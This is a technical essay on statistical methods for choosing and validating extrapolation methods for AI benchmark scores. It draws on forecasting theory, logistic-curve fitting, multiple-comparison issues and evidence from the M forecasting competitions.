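A forecaster choosing a method for a benchmark that will appear next year needs both of the last two properties, but a limited form of them is enough. The new scores don't have to resemble past scores, and the methods' errors can all rise, as long as the method that used to have the smallest expected error still does.

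### A measure of how much has changed

Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, define a quantity, the discrepancy, that expresses this idea. It applies to a process that may change over time in any way. For a list of extrapolation methods, it is

disc = max over A of [expected next error of A − Σ q_t × (expected error of A at time t)].

The sum runs over the past forecasts, and each expected error is conditional on what was known just before that forecast. The forecaster chooses the weights q_t, which usually add up to 1. The discrepancy is then the largest amount by which any method's expected error on the next forecast exceeds the weighted average of its past expected errors. It is zero if the observations are independent and come from the same distribution.

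Their main theorem bounds the next error in terms of the past ones. For a fixed list of *N* methods whose errors lie between 0 and *M*, it implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, every method satisfies

expected next error ≤ Σ q_t × (observed error at time t) + disc + M √(2 ln(N/δ) Σ q_t²).

The last term accounts for luck in the past errors. With equal weights, it shrinks as the number of past forecasts grows, but the discrepancy doesn't have to, because how well the methods work can change however long the record is.

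Kuznetsov and Mohri illustrate the definition with a random walk around a circle of numbered positions. At each step the walker moves one position down with probability *p* and one up otherwise. Unless the walk starts from its equilibrium distribution, the probability of being at a given position changes with time, so the process isn't stationary. If the forecasts are weighted averages of the two neighbouring positions, each has the same expected error at every step, wherever the walker is, so the discrepancy is zero. If the weights don't have to add to 1, the expected errors can depend on the walker's position, and the discrepancy may not be zero. Whether a change in the process matters therefore depends on the methods under comparison and on how the forecaster scores them.

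The weights can also reduce the discrepancy. Suppose the walker's probability of moving down depends on its position. An equal-weight average of all past errors is then generally misleading, and averaging only the errors from times when the walker stood at its present position avoids this problem. Similarly, if the best model now scores 80% on a benchmark, backtest errors from periods when other benchmarks stood near 80% are more relevant than errors from their first year, so a forecaster could weight them more heavily. This leaves a smaller sample, however, which makes the last term of the bound larger.

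To choose between methods, we need a limit on how much each method's expected error can change in either direction. If no method's expected error can move by more than *d*, a method that led by more than 2*d* in the past will still lead. With a lead of 4 percentage points, for example, the ranking holds if each method's expected error shifts by less than 2 points. Kuznetsov and Mohri show that the discrepancy can be estimated from data under additional assumptions. These assumptions are necessary because the discrepancy is defined using the expected error of a forecast whose result is still unknown. If the way models improve changes with the next release, past scores may show no sign of that change.

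### Validation when a process drifts

A theorem in *Predictive, finite-sample model choice for time series under stationarity and non-stationarity* (Kley, Preuß and Fryzlewicz, 2019) shows when the type of forecast that did better on past data is likely to keep doing better. It compares two types of forecast, both weighted sums of the most recent values. One estimates the weights from the whole history, as if they were constant, and the other uses only a recent window, in case they have changed.

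The second type isn't always better, even when the weights do change. In one example, each value depended on the previous two, with weights that drifted slowly. With 50 observations, the best forecasts came from a model that used only the last value and a constant weight. With 500, it was worth including the second value, but still with constant weights. Estimates from a recent window did clearly better only with 5,000. The correct model has more to estimate, and in a short series the estimation errors outweigh the benefit of using the correct model. So even with evidence that growth on a benchmark has changed, a forecaster may do better to keep the older scores.

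Kley and colleagues therefore choose between the two types by how well they forecast. They set aside the last part of the data and split it into two equal validation sets. They use the first set to pick the best version within each type and the second to compare the two winners. The user can require the recent-window forecast to win this comparison by a chosen margin. The second set is necessary because the recent-window type has many more versions (up to 200 in their simulations, compared with 8 for the other type), so one of them is likely to do well on the first set by luck.

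Their theorem gives a lower limit for the probability that the comparison comes out the same way on the second validation set and on a future set of the same size. This limit approaches 100% as the validation sets and estimation windows grow. The main conditions are that the relations between successive values change smoothly and slowly, that distant observations are nearly independent, and that the two types differ enough in accuracy. The theorem also assumes that the series has an average of zero at all times, so a forecaster would first have to remove the trend from a benchmark series. It doesn't cover a sudden break in the trend, like one that a new training technique might cause.

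Large samples are important here. In one simulation with 100 observations, each set contained only 12, and the margin was 1%. For forecasts one step ahead, the second validation set and the future data favoured the same type in 53% of runs. They would have agreed in 51% by chance, given how often each favoured the recent window. With 10,000 observations and no margin, they agreed in 99%. A single benchmark rarely has even 100 scores, so a forecaster has little chance of identifying the better method from one benchmark alone. Pooling benchmarks gives more data, but then the series have to resemble one another.

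### Scores that nobody sampled at random

The theorems about series drawn from one source assume that the forecaster sees a fair sample of them. But researchers and developers choose which benchmarks to build and which models to run on them. *No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) examines validation with data from human activity that the researcher doesn't control. It covers recommender systems and question answering, so applying it to benchmark series is an analogy.

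Nickel represents a recommender system's task as a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. The system is given the ratings people chose to give and must predict the rest. Popular films have many ratings, but most films have few. Nickel assumes that the complete table has rank at most *k*, which means roughly that *k* underlying factors account for every rating. He gives equal weight to all such tables that fit the known ratings. A valid test of the predictions then requires every user and every film to be connected to the rest by at least *k* ratings. If this condition fails, no calculation from the known ratings can reliably estimate the error over the whole table, even with corrections designed for biased samples.

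The condition quickly becomes hard to meet as the number of factors grows. With numbers chosen to match a well-known data set of book ratings, Nickel calculates that there are enough ratings for all users with 8 factors, for 59% with 10, and for 11% with 20. He also fitted 100 different tables to a standard set of film ratings, and all reproduced the known ratings almost exactly. For half of the missing ratings, the largest disagreement between the tables was more than 77% of the maximum possible.

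Like the no-free-lunch theorems, this result is pessimistic because it gives every possibility equal weight, although Nickel considers a much smaller set of possibilities. His conclusion still allows validation to work for predictions about the same kind of data that people choose to produce. By analogy, backtests on well-known benchmarks can be useful evidence about the next well-known benchmark, but they are much weaker evidence about how fast AI models will improve at tasks that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

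### Which benchmarks exist

Benchmark designers try to make new tests hard for current models, which lowers the starting score and can also exaggerate the first improvement. Suppose two equally capable models each solve half of a set of candidate tasks, with no correlation between which tasks they solve. If the designer keeps only the tasks that the first model failed, that model scores 0% on the finished benchmark and the second scores 50%. A chart of the two results would show a gain of 50 points without any progress in capability. The effect is usually smaller in practice because real models tend to fail on the same tasks. Its size also depends on how the designer chose the tasks, and a backtest that mixes differently designed benchmarks may reward a method for predicting this selection effect.

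Developers also train their models to do well on benchmarks that customers and journalists watch. Scores on a popular test can then rise faster than scores on a similar test that gets little attention, and the growth rate may change when a test becomes popular. If most past series come from popular tests, the method with the best record may be the one that best predicts scores on tests developers train for. Its record is a poor guide to how well it will predict scores on an obscure benchmark, or on one whose designers keep the tasks secret to make such training difficult.

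Evaluators tend to drop a benchmark once models approach the top score, so the series lacks the part where growth levels off. Without those scores, a backtest can't show that a logistic curve predicts the plateau better than an exponential or a straight line, which would eventually predict more than 100%. A benchmark on which models make no progress also attracts little interest and may never collect the four or five scores that a backtest needs. The record therefore overrepresents benchmarks with rapid progress, observed while that progress was under way.

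A method's track record can still be useful despite this kind of selection. If the new benchmark was selected in the same way as the old ones, and the forecaster wants to predict scores only while people still use it, the series may be exchangeable. The record is less relevant to a different question, such as how capable models will be after the benchmark saturates. It is also less relevant when designers change how they build tests, for example by replacing short questions with week-long projects, because the new series then comes from a different source.

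### Meta-induction

*In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) defends a way of using track records that needs no assumption about how the future resembles the past. Schurz calls it meta-induction because it applies induction to prediction methods instead of directly to events. He accepts that nobody can prove in advance that any method will succeed, since they might all fail. He claims only that meta-induction is optimal among the methods available to the forecaster, which can be true even if none of them is good.

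The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had tried to defend ordinary induction in a similar way, as the best we can do. But some other method might do better. For example, we cannot rule out in advance that a clairvoyant could predict events that past patterns don't reveal. Schurz answers that a meta-inductivist would notice the clairvoyant's success and start using those predictions. The argument covers only methods whose predictions and past results the forecaster can see.

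The simplest way to use past records is to imitate whichever method has been best so far. A forecaster who runs a cross-series comparison and adopts the winner is doing this. Schurz points out that it isn't always optimal. Suppose one method makes errors of 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1, and another makes errors of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, with both continuing to alternate. From the second round onwards, the method with the smaller total error is always about to make an error of 1, so a forecaster who imitates the best method so far is wrong by 1 every time, although both methods have an average error of about 0.5.

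A weighted average of the methods avoids this. In the version that Schurz recommends, each method's weight depends on its past success according to

weight of method i ∝ exp(−η × total past error of i),

where η determines how quickly the weights respond. The same procedure is standard in machine learning, where it is known as the exponentially weighted average forecaster. It requires a convex loss function, which means that the error of an averaged forecast is never larger than the average of the separate errors. Absolute and squared errors both satisfy this.

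The guarantee limits the forecaster's regret, the amount by which the total error exceeds that of the best single method. *MetaCURL* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, restates the standard result for *N* methods, *T* rounds and convex losses between 0 and 1:

total regret ≤ ln N/η + Tη/8.

The proof tracks *W*, the sum of exp(−η × total error) over all the methods. *W* starts at *N*. After *T* rounds it is at least exp(−η × total error of the best method), because that is one of its terms. In each round, ln *W* falls by at least η × (the forecaster's error in that round) − η²/8. Adding up the rounds and comparing the start with the end gives the bound. The bound is smallest when η = √(8 ln N/T), and dividing it by *T* then gives an average regret of at most √(ln N/(2T)).

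To choose η this way, the forecaster must know the number of rounds in advance. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proves a slightly weaker bound without this condition. Schurz's bound has the same form but is 1.77 times as large. For squared error, *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives a bound that falls faster as the number of rounds grows. With eight methods, the limits are as follows.

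| Type of loss, between 0 and 1 | Limit on average regret | T = 20 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, number of rounds known | √(ln N/(2T)) | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Convex, number of rounds unknown | √(ln N/T) | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Squared error | 2 ln N/T | 0.21 | 0.004 |

A round here is one forecast whose result arrives before the forecaster updates the weights. If the error is the absolute distance between predicted and actual scores, 0.23 is 23 percentage points. In the first section's example, the linear and logistic forecasts for one year ahead were only 9 points apart. So after 20 rounds, the guarantee is too loose to help much with a choice like this, although the actual regret may be far below the limit.

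The result also holds only if the error has a maximum possible size. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it for losses between 0 and *L*. With η adjusted to this range, the limit on regret is *L* times as large. On a percentage benchmark, the maximum error is 100 points. For the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a forecaster would have to impose a maximum for the guarantee to apply.

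None of this contradicts the no-free-lunch theorems, because the guarantee only compares the forecaster with the available methods. If none of the eight curves accounts for a benchmark's answer key being wrong for 40% of its tasks, their weighted average won't either. Schurz accepts this and recommends adding meta-induction to a good set of methods. Forecasters can also add methods over time, and the long-run guarantee still holds if the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially.

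Schurz uses the result to argue for induction in two steps. First, the mathematics justifies meta-induction without any assumption about the world. Second, the observed success of inductive methods, such as extending regular patterns, justifies continuing to favour them, because meta-induction favours methods that have succeeded. The second step doesn't establish that these methods will succeed next time. Suppose the logistic method has had the smallest errors for 20 rounds and has almost all the weight. In round 21 the benchmark departs from the logistic curve, and the straight line is right. The meta-inductivist's error is then almost as large as the logistic method's, but the guarantee still holds if the logistic method remains the best over all 21 rounds.

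The guarantee therefore suits an organisation that makes many forecasts and cares about their total error. Someone making one decision based on one forecast still needs a reason to think the next round will be like the earlier ones.

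## How much data the choice requires

Even if past series are good evidence about a new one, a forecaster may have too few of them to tell which method is better. Each series may also have too few scores, because benchmarks often saturate after a handful, and early scores look much the same whether or not growth is about to level off. Later scores help locate a ceiling, but ranking the methods requires more independent series.

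### Why early scores cannot fix a ceiling

Far to the left of its midpoint *m*, a logistic curve with ceiling *L* is almost the same as the exponential L·e^(k(t − m)). Dividing the first by the second gives

logistic / exponential = 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − m))) = 1 − y/L.

The logistic curve falls below its matching exponential by a fraction equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. With a ceiling of 100 points, when the logistic curve is at 10 points, the exponential is at 11.1, so the logistic curve is 10% lower.

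The forecaster sees an even smaller gap, because they don't know the matching exponential in advance and must fit one to the scores. The fitted curve grows slightly more slowly than the matching one, which removes most of the gap. The table shows this for five evenly spaced scores that start at 1% and lie exactly on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The forecaster fits the exponential by least squares on the log scale. The last column gives the standard error of the final score on a 500-question test, treating the questions as a random sample of possible questions.

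| Final score | Gap to the matching exponential | Gap to the fitted exponential | Standard error, as a share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.4% | 13% |
| 25% | 25% | 5.4% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 15% | 4.5% |

In the first row, the noise is more than nine times the gap, and the test would need over 45,000 questions to reduce the noise to the size of the gap. The gap clearly exceeds the noise only when the series has come about halfway.

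Logistic curves with different ceilings are just as hard to tell apart. One with a ceiling of 50% also passes within 1.4% of all five scores in the first row. If the series doubles in length, this curve predicts 37%, the true one 55%, and the exponential 102%. On an ordinary benchmark, the known maximum score rules out some of these curves, but nobody knows whether the time horizon or a capability index has a ceiling.

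Collecting more scores from the same early period helps little. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) examines simulated growth data with 22 observations from the first five days, which were enough to estimate the growth rate but not the maximum size.

Later observations can make estimates of a curve's final level much more precise. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, simulated epidemics whose total number of cases follows a generalized logistic curve, with 500 simulated data sets for each setting. They fitted the curve to the first 20 days, then the first 30, and so on up to 90, and recorded the ratio of the upper to the lower end of each parameter's confidence interval. The final size of the epidemic was the hardest parameter to estimate. Data from before the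 peak in new cases, which on this curve comes when the total is about half its final size, barely narrowed down the estimate. With noisy data, the confidence interval for final size could even widen as growth began to slow, but it narrowed sharply once the data included days after the peak.

*Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, found the same in real data. Its estimates of the final size of the outbreaks settled only when the data ran slightly past the turning point. Outside knowledge could partly replace the missing data. Mosquitoes become scarce in Brazil from May, which suggested the turning point would come before then. Fixing a plausible date for it made the estimates converge. A benchmark's known maximum score can partly replace missing data in a similar way.

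A close fit to the early data doesn't show that a model will forecast well. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) make this point about epidemic models, which can reproduce past cases remarkably well if someone chooses suitable parameters. A narrow confidence interval can also mislead. Karami and colleagues examined 104 combinations of model, parameter and noise for which the longest data window gave a narrow interval. In 27 of them, the 95% interval contained the true value less than 90% of the time.

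Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis ran about 35,000 logistic fits on simulated data to measure the error in the estimated ceiling, as Modis describes in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis reports that if the data cover half of the curve and each point is uncertain by 10%, the estimated ceiling is within 20% of the true one with 95% confidence. He adds that fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low, so he fits the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeps the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

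In a backtest on the early part of a series, a logistic curve whose ceiling is estimated from the data may predict worse than an exponential even if growth really is logistic, because the fit puts the ceiling too low. A forecaster could then wrongly conclude that the series has no ceiling. Fixing the ceiling in advance avoids this problem, but that is a different extrapolation method and needs its own backtest.

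### Telling one S-curve from another

Knowing that a series will level off still leaves the question of which S-curve it follows. The main alternative to the logistic is the Gompertz curve,

y = L·exp(−b·e^(−ct)),

which grows fastest at 37% of its ceiling instead of 50% and then takes longer to level off. Franses (1994), in *A Method to Select Between Gompertz and Logistic Trend Curves*, devised a test that doesn't require the forecaster to know the ceiling or to hold back any data. It starts from the growth between successive values, g = ln(y_t) − ln(y_(t−1)). On a Gompertz curve, ln(g) is a straight line in time. On a logistic curve it bends. The forecaster fits

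ln(g) = δ + γt + τt²

and divides the estimate of τ by its standard error. A ratio far from zero indicates a logistic curve, and a ratio near zero a Gompertz curve.

Franses applied the test to the number of tractors in Spain from the early 1950s to the mid-1970s and obtained a ratio of −3.74, which points to a logistic curve. For the number of cars in the Netherlands from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s, the ratio was 1.03, which is consistent with a Gompertz curve. He also reports that the test detected logistic curves almost every time in a small simulation, but he doesn't give the details.

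Both of his series have more than 20 annual values. The benchmark scores of 10%, 18%, 30% and 46% from the first section yield only three values of *g*. The equation has three coefficients, so it fits them perfectly and leaves nothing from which to calculate a standard error. With five scores, the ratio would have to exceed 12.7 to be significant at the 5% level. With six, it would have to exceed 4.3, so even the ratio for Spanish tractors would fall short. A short series will therefore nearly always pass as a Gompertz curve, because that is the test's default. The test also assumes equal time intervals, but AI developers release models irregularly. Interpolating values at fixed dates would produce more data points without adding information.

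Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 models from the literature and sorted them into three classes by when growth is fastest. When they tried to select models for simulated data sets based on fit and stability, they could identify a class of possible models more easily than the best single one. They therefore combined the forecasts of several models, and the combinations tended to outperform the individual forecasts. This suggests that a benchmark forecaster may be able to learn roughly when growth will slow without learning which formula describes the slowdown.

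Data from similar series can partly compensate for having few values in each one. Bewley and Griffiths (2003), in *The penetration of CDs in the sound recording market*, compared 12 models of the market share of compact discs in 12 countries. They used annual data starting in 1984 and ending in 1990, 1993 or 1996, which gave 7, 10 or 13 values per country. In the shortest sample, it wasn't clear whether growth had begun to slow. By 1996 the ceiling was fairly easy to estimate. Estimated ceilings and forecasts were extremely sensitive to the choice of model, and some models allowed market shares above 100%. Yet one model, a flexible variant of the logistic, had reasonably strong support at all three sample sizes.

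Bewley and Griffiths picked an unusually favourable case. The same multinational companies sold CDs in all 12 countries, no other major new format appeared, and relative prices changed little. These conditions made the series alike, so evidence from one country was relevant to the others. They also mean that the 12 countries were not independent tests, because anything specific to CDs that favoured the winning model would have favoured it in every country.

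### How many series a ranking needs

When one method beats another across several series, the lead may be due to luck. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods on six benchmarks. The best method had an average RMSE of 0.082, against 0.095 for the runner-up, a lead of 1.3 percentage points. The number of benchmarks needed to establish a lead of this size depends on how much the difference between the two methods' errors varies from one benchmark to the next.

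Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 4 points. This is an assumed value, chosen for illustration. The usual formula for the number of independent series is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / lead)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a comparison of two equally good methods produces a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the lead if it is real, at 80%. With a standard deviation of 4 and a lead of 1.3, the formula gives about 74 series.

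The number of series required depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. If it is 2 points, 19 series are enough, but if it is 8 points, the comparison needs almost 300. Detecting a lead twice as large would take a quarter as many series. With six independent series and a standard deviation of 4 points, the chance of detecting a true lead of 1.3 points is about one in eight. The chance of detection would reach 80% only if the true lead were about 4.6 points, more than half of the best method's RMSE.

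A forecaster who has to choose a method can reasonably pick the one with the better record, even if its lead isn't statistically significant. If the true lead is 1.3 points, the better method will come out ahead across six independent series about 79% of the time, which is much better than choosing at random. A wrong choice also raises RMSE by only 1.3 points on average. The power calculation matters more when someone treats the winner as established and ignores the other forecasts, particularly if the methods diverge beyond the dates the backtest covered.

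### Benchmarks that share their errors

The calculation so far assumes that the benchmark series are independent. They aren't, because the same model releases drive the scores on many of them. If one release scores far above the trend on six benchmarks, the exponential will look better than the straight line on all six, but that is closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

All six benchmarks in the comparison by Pimpale and colleagues have this problem, since they use scores from the same 38 models. The paper also cites a finding by Ruan and colleagues that a single underlying factor accounts for about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores. The relevant correlation is between the differences in the two methods' errors, and it isn't necessarily 0.8. If both methods miss a jump by the same amount, the difference is zero.

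If every pair of series has the same correlation *r*, the effective number of series is

n_effective = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If the series are independent, the variance of the average difference is the variance of a single difference divided by *n*. If they are correlated, each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of different series adds a covariance, and together these multiply the result by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. As *n* grows, the effective number of series approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it.

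| Correlation | 6 series | 20 series | 100 series | No limit on series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, which is also an assumed value, six benchmarks provide as much information as 2.4 independent ones, and the probability that the better method comes out ahead drops from 79% to 69%. Adding more benchmarks can't raise the equivalent number above 3.3 or the probability above 72%. Matching 74 independent series requires a correlation below about 0.014, and at 0.01 it would take roughly 280 benchmarks.

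Covering more time helps more than adding benchmarks from the same years. If surprises on benchmarks from the same period have a correlation of 0.3, 18 benchmarks from one period provide about as much information as three independent series. Six benchmarks from each of three periods would provide as much as 7.2 independent series, if surprises were unrelated across periods. But older periods involve different kinds of models and tests, so going further back risks including series that no longer resemble the new one.

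### Forecasts that share their outcomes

A similar problem arises within a single series when test windows overlap. A six-month forecast made in June and another made in July have five months in common. If an unexpectedly strong model appears in September, both will be too low. If the correlation between two forecasts' errors equals the share of the window they have in common, 24 monthly forecasts, each six months ahead, provide about as much information as 4.4 independent ones.

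The six-month windows in Epoch AI's backtests overlap heavily. The backtests start in January 2024 for the time horizon and in January 2025 for an index built from WeirdML results. Because the analysis was published in April 2026, the time horizon backtest can contain at most four non-overlapping windows and the WeirdML backtest at most two. Daily interpolation adds data points but does not increase the number of non-overlapping windows.

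The Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, takes this overlap into account. For each forecast date, the user calculates how much larger one method's error was than the other's, usually after squaring both. The test statistic is

DM = average difference / √(V/T), where V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_(h−1)).

*T* is the number of forecasts and *h* the number of steps ahead. γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γ_k is the covariance between differences *k* steps apart. If forecasts with overlapping windows tend to favour the same method, the covariances are positive and *V* is larger, so a method needs a bigger lead to reach significance. Values of the test statistic beyond about ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level when *T* is large.

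The same test can handle benchmarks whose forecast errors are correlated. The forecaster first averages the differences over all benchmarks for each date, then applies the test to these averages, so a release that caused large errors for every method on every benchmark counts only once. The number of observations is then the number of dates, regardless of how many benchmarks there are.

Estimating five covariances from only 24 forecasts is unreliable, and the Diebold-Mariano test finds significant differences too often in small samples. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction in 1997 that reduces this error. The test also assumes that the average difference between the methods stays the same over time. Using past rankings to choose a method for a later date relies on the same stability.

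### Why the winner's lead looks too large

Comparing many methods also introduces a bias, because the method with the lowest average error is probably lucky as well as good, and the luck won't carry over to the next benchmark. Suppose six methods are equally good, the difference between any two varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the six benchmarks carry as much information as 2.4 independent ones. If the errors are normally distributed and independent between methods, the winner's RMSE will on average be 2.3 points below its true value and 1.1 points below the runner-up's, even though the methods are equally good. The observed lead of 1.3 points is barely larger than that 1.1.

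Comparing more methods requires more data. Eight methods form 28 pairs. If all eight are equally good and the forecaster tests every pair at the 5% level, an average of 1.4 tests will still show a significant difference. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 28 tests, this raises the number of independent series needed to detect the 1.3-point lead from 74 to about 149.

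A forecaster can also vary the error measure and the data treatment. Epoch AI's eight curves, five error measures and four data treatments produce 160 average errors for each capability measure. Anyone who searched these for the combination with the clearest winner would probably find an impressive one. Epoch AI reduced the risk of selecting results this way by fixing its main horizon in advance and checking whether its conclusions held across the data treatments. But all 160 figures come from the same few releases, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among 160 independent figures would be.

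A second validation set, like the one Kley and colleagues use, removes the bias in the winning method's lead, but it should come from later dates. If it consists of other benchmarks from the same years, the model releases that helped the method win the first time will help it again.

Epoch AI also reports a set of best-performing curves instead of a single winner. It repeats the comparison, leaving out one observation each time, or a block of 10% of the data for daily values. Any curve that beats the original winner in at least 5% of the repetitions joins the set. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test. The technique shows whether the ranking depends on a single release, but it can make the ranking look more certain than it is, because dropping one observation changes little. For an average of 16 independent values, leaving one out typically shifts the result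 by a fifteenth of the standard deviation, while the standard error is a quarter of it.

The model confidence set, which Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason introduced in 2011, is a formal version of the same idea. The procedure starts with all the methods and tests whether they could have the same expected error. If the test rejects this, the procedure drops the worst method and repeats the test on the rest until it finds no significant difference. With enough data, the remaining set contains the best method with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The test accounts for the number of methods, and the user can allow for overlapping windows by resampling the data in blocks of consecutive dates. When data are scarce, the procedure usually stops early and keeps most of the candidates. A forecaster who then uses only the method with the lowest average error is relying on a difference that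 the test did not find significant.

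## Comparisons of methods on other kinds of series

AI benchmarks provide too few independent series to distinguish between methods whose errors differ by a point or two. Researchers in economics, marketing and engineering have run similar backtests on many more series for decades. Their results apply to AI benchmarks only to the extent that those series resemble series of benchmark scores, which are short, bounded and usually rising.

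### The M competitions

The largest comparisons are the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982 with 1,001 series. The organizers withhold the end of each series and score all entrants' forecasts against the withheld values. *The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) reports on the third round, which compared 24 methods. According to the International Institute of Forecasters, 645 of its 3,003 series were yearly, 756 quarterly and 1,428 monthly, and most came from business, economics and demography. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) covers 61 methods and 100,000 series. The fifth round used daily sales at Walmart.

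M3, M4 and M5 each used a different error measure, and lower values are better in all three. M3 used a symmetric percentage error (sMAPE), the average of 200 × |y − f| / (y + f) for outcome *y* and forecast *f*. M4 used sMAPE and a second error measure. It divided each by the same measure's value for a forecast that repeats the last value after adjusting for the season, then averaged the two ratios. M5 compared squared errors with the typical day-to-day change in past sales and gave more weight to products with more revenue.

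| | M3 (2000) | M4 (2018) | M5 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 3,003 | 100,000 | 42,840 |
| Furthest forecast | 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months | The same, plus weeks, days and hours | 28 days |
| Winner's error | 13.01% | 0.821 | 0.520 |
| Runner-up's error | 13.19% | 0.838 | 0.528 |
| Error of a simple reference | 13.52% (average of three smoothing methods) | 0.898 (the same average) | 0.671 (exponential smoothing) |

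The Theta method, which won M3, was itself simple. Rob Hyndman and Baki Billah showed in 2003 that it amounts to exponential smoothing, a weighted average in which recent values count most, plus a straight-line trend with half the slope a regression would give. Halving the trend works well on business series, whose growth often slows, but it would work badly on a benchmark whose scores are still accelerating. The half-yearly scores in the first section, 10%, 18%, 30% and 46%, have a regression slope of 12 points per half-year. Adding half of that, 6 points, to the latest score for each of the next two half-years gives 58% one year ahead, compared with the 68% given by the full straight line and the 77% given by the logistic curve.

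The general lessons held up better than the rankings of individual methods. University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* describes M3's conclusions as similar to those of the first two rounds: complicated methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones, an average of several methods usually beat its component methods, and the ranking changed with the error measure and the horizon. In M4, however, the Theta method scored 0.897, barely ahead of the simple average and about 9% behind the winning method, which Slawek Smyl of Uber built by combining exponential smoothing with a neural network.

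Even a conclusion about a whole class of methods can reverse from one competition to the next. University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and Their Far Reaching Contributions* reports that, of the six M4 entries that relied on machine learning alone, none beat the simple average and only one beat the seasonally adjusted last value. Two years later, a machine-learning entry based on decision trees won M5 with an error 22% below that of the best simple reference method. M5's Walmart data covered thousands of related products and included prices and calendar events, which gave such a method much more to learn from. A benchmark forecaster has a few dozen short series, a position closer to that of the M3 entrants.

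In the M6 competition, 163 teams forecast probabilities instead of single values. For a year, they predicted how 100 financial assets would rank by their returns over the next four weeks. Fewer than a quarter of the teams did better than a forecast that gave every rank equal probability. Financial returns are closer than most data to the patternless case in the no-free-lunch theorems, so sophisticated methods helped little.

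The yearly M3 series are the most relevant to benchmark scores because they are short, many with about 20 values. Kang, Hyndman and Li (2019), in *GRATIS*, reran nine standard methods on the M3 data. Their measure, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), divides a method's average error by the average error that a naive forecast, such as repeating the last value, makes on the known data. On the yearly series, the best single method had a median MASE of 1.898. Four others that can follow a trend came within 5% of it, including a random walk with drift (1.929), which adds the average past change to the latest value. Repeating the last value was 19% worse than the best method, and a neural network was 23% worse. For a short series with a trend, these results support following the trend and avoiding very flexible methods, but they give little basis for choosing among trend-following methods.

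### Averaging the forecasts

A forecaster who can't tell which method is best can average several of them. The simple reference method in M3 and M4 did this with three types of exponential smoothing, and 12 of the 17 most accurate M4 entries were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. An exact identity explains part of their success. For any set of forecasts,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts.

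The squared error of the average forecast equals the methods' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. The variance can't be negative, so the average forecast never has a larger squared error than the methods have on average. Suppose the straight line gives 68%, the logistic curve gives 77%, and the score turns out to be 74%. The two squared errors average 22.5 and the variance of the forecasts is 20.25, so the combined forecast of 72.5% has a squared error of 2.25.

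The benefit is large here because the two errors have opposite signs. If the score turns out to be 90%, both methods are too low, and the combined forecast misses by 17.5 points, compared with 22 for the line and 13 for the logistic curve. Averaging protects against choosing the worst method, but it can't correct an error that all the methods share, such as one caused by an unforeseen trend break.

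Including poor methods can also make an average forecast less accurate. Across all the M3 series that Kang and colleagues tested, an equal average of the nine methods had a median MASE of 0.872, while the best single method had 0.855. The nine included two methods that ignore the trend and another with an error of 1.326. An average of trends fitted to benchmark scores would have the same problem if it included an exponential that predicts a score above 100%.

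Researchers are still studying forecast combination. *ReNF*, a 2026 paper on neural forecasters, starts from the hypothesis that generating and combining several forecasts is essential to reducing their uncertainty.

### Picking a method from the features of a series

If different methods suit different series, a forecaster might do better to examine a series before choosing a method. Everett Adam reported in 1973 that the statistical characteristics of a series are related to how accurate each method is on it. Kang and colleagues cite this work and the no-free-lunch theorem as reasons to choose a method for each series separately.

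Kang and colleagues generated 10,000 yearly, 10,000 quarterly and 10,000 monthly artificial series by drawing the parameters of a flexible statistical model at random. They described each series by 26 features, such as the strength of its trend, its curvature and its largest shift in level, and recorded the error of each of the nine methods. They then fitted a regression to predict the errors from the features. For a new series, their procedure either selects the method with the lowest predicted error or averages the forecasts of all nine, giving more weight to methods with lower predicted errors.

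| Median MASE on M3 | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 1.898 | 0.831 | 0.699 | 0.855 |
| Equal average of nine | 1.964 | 0.834 | 0.736 | 0.872 |
| Selection by features | 1.713 | 0.792 | 0.694 | 0.831 |
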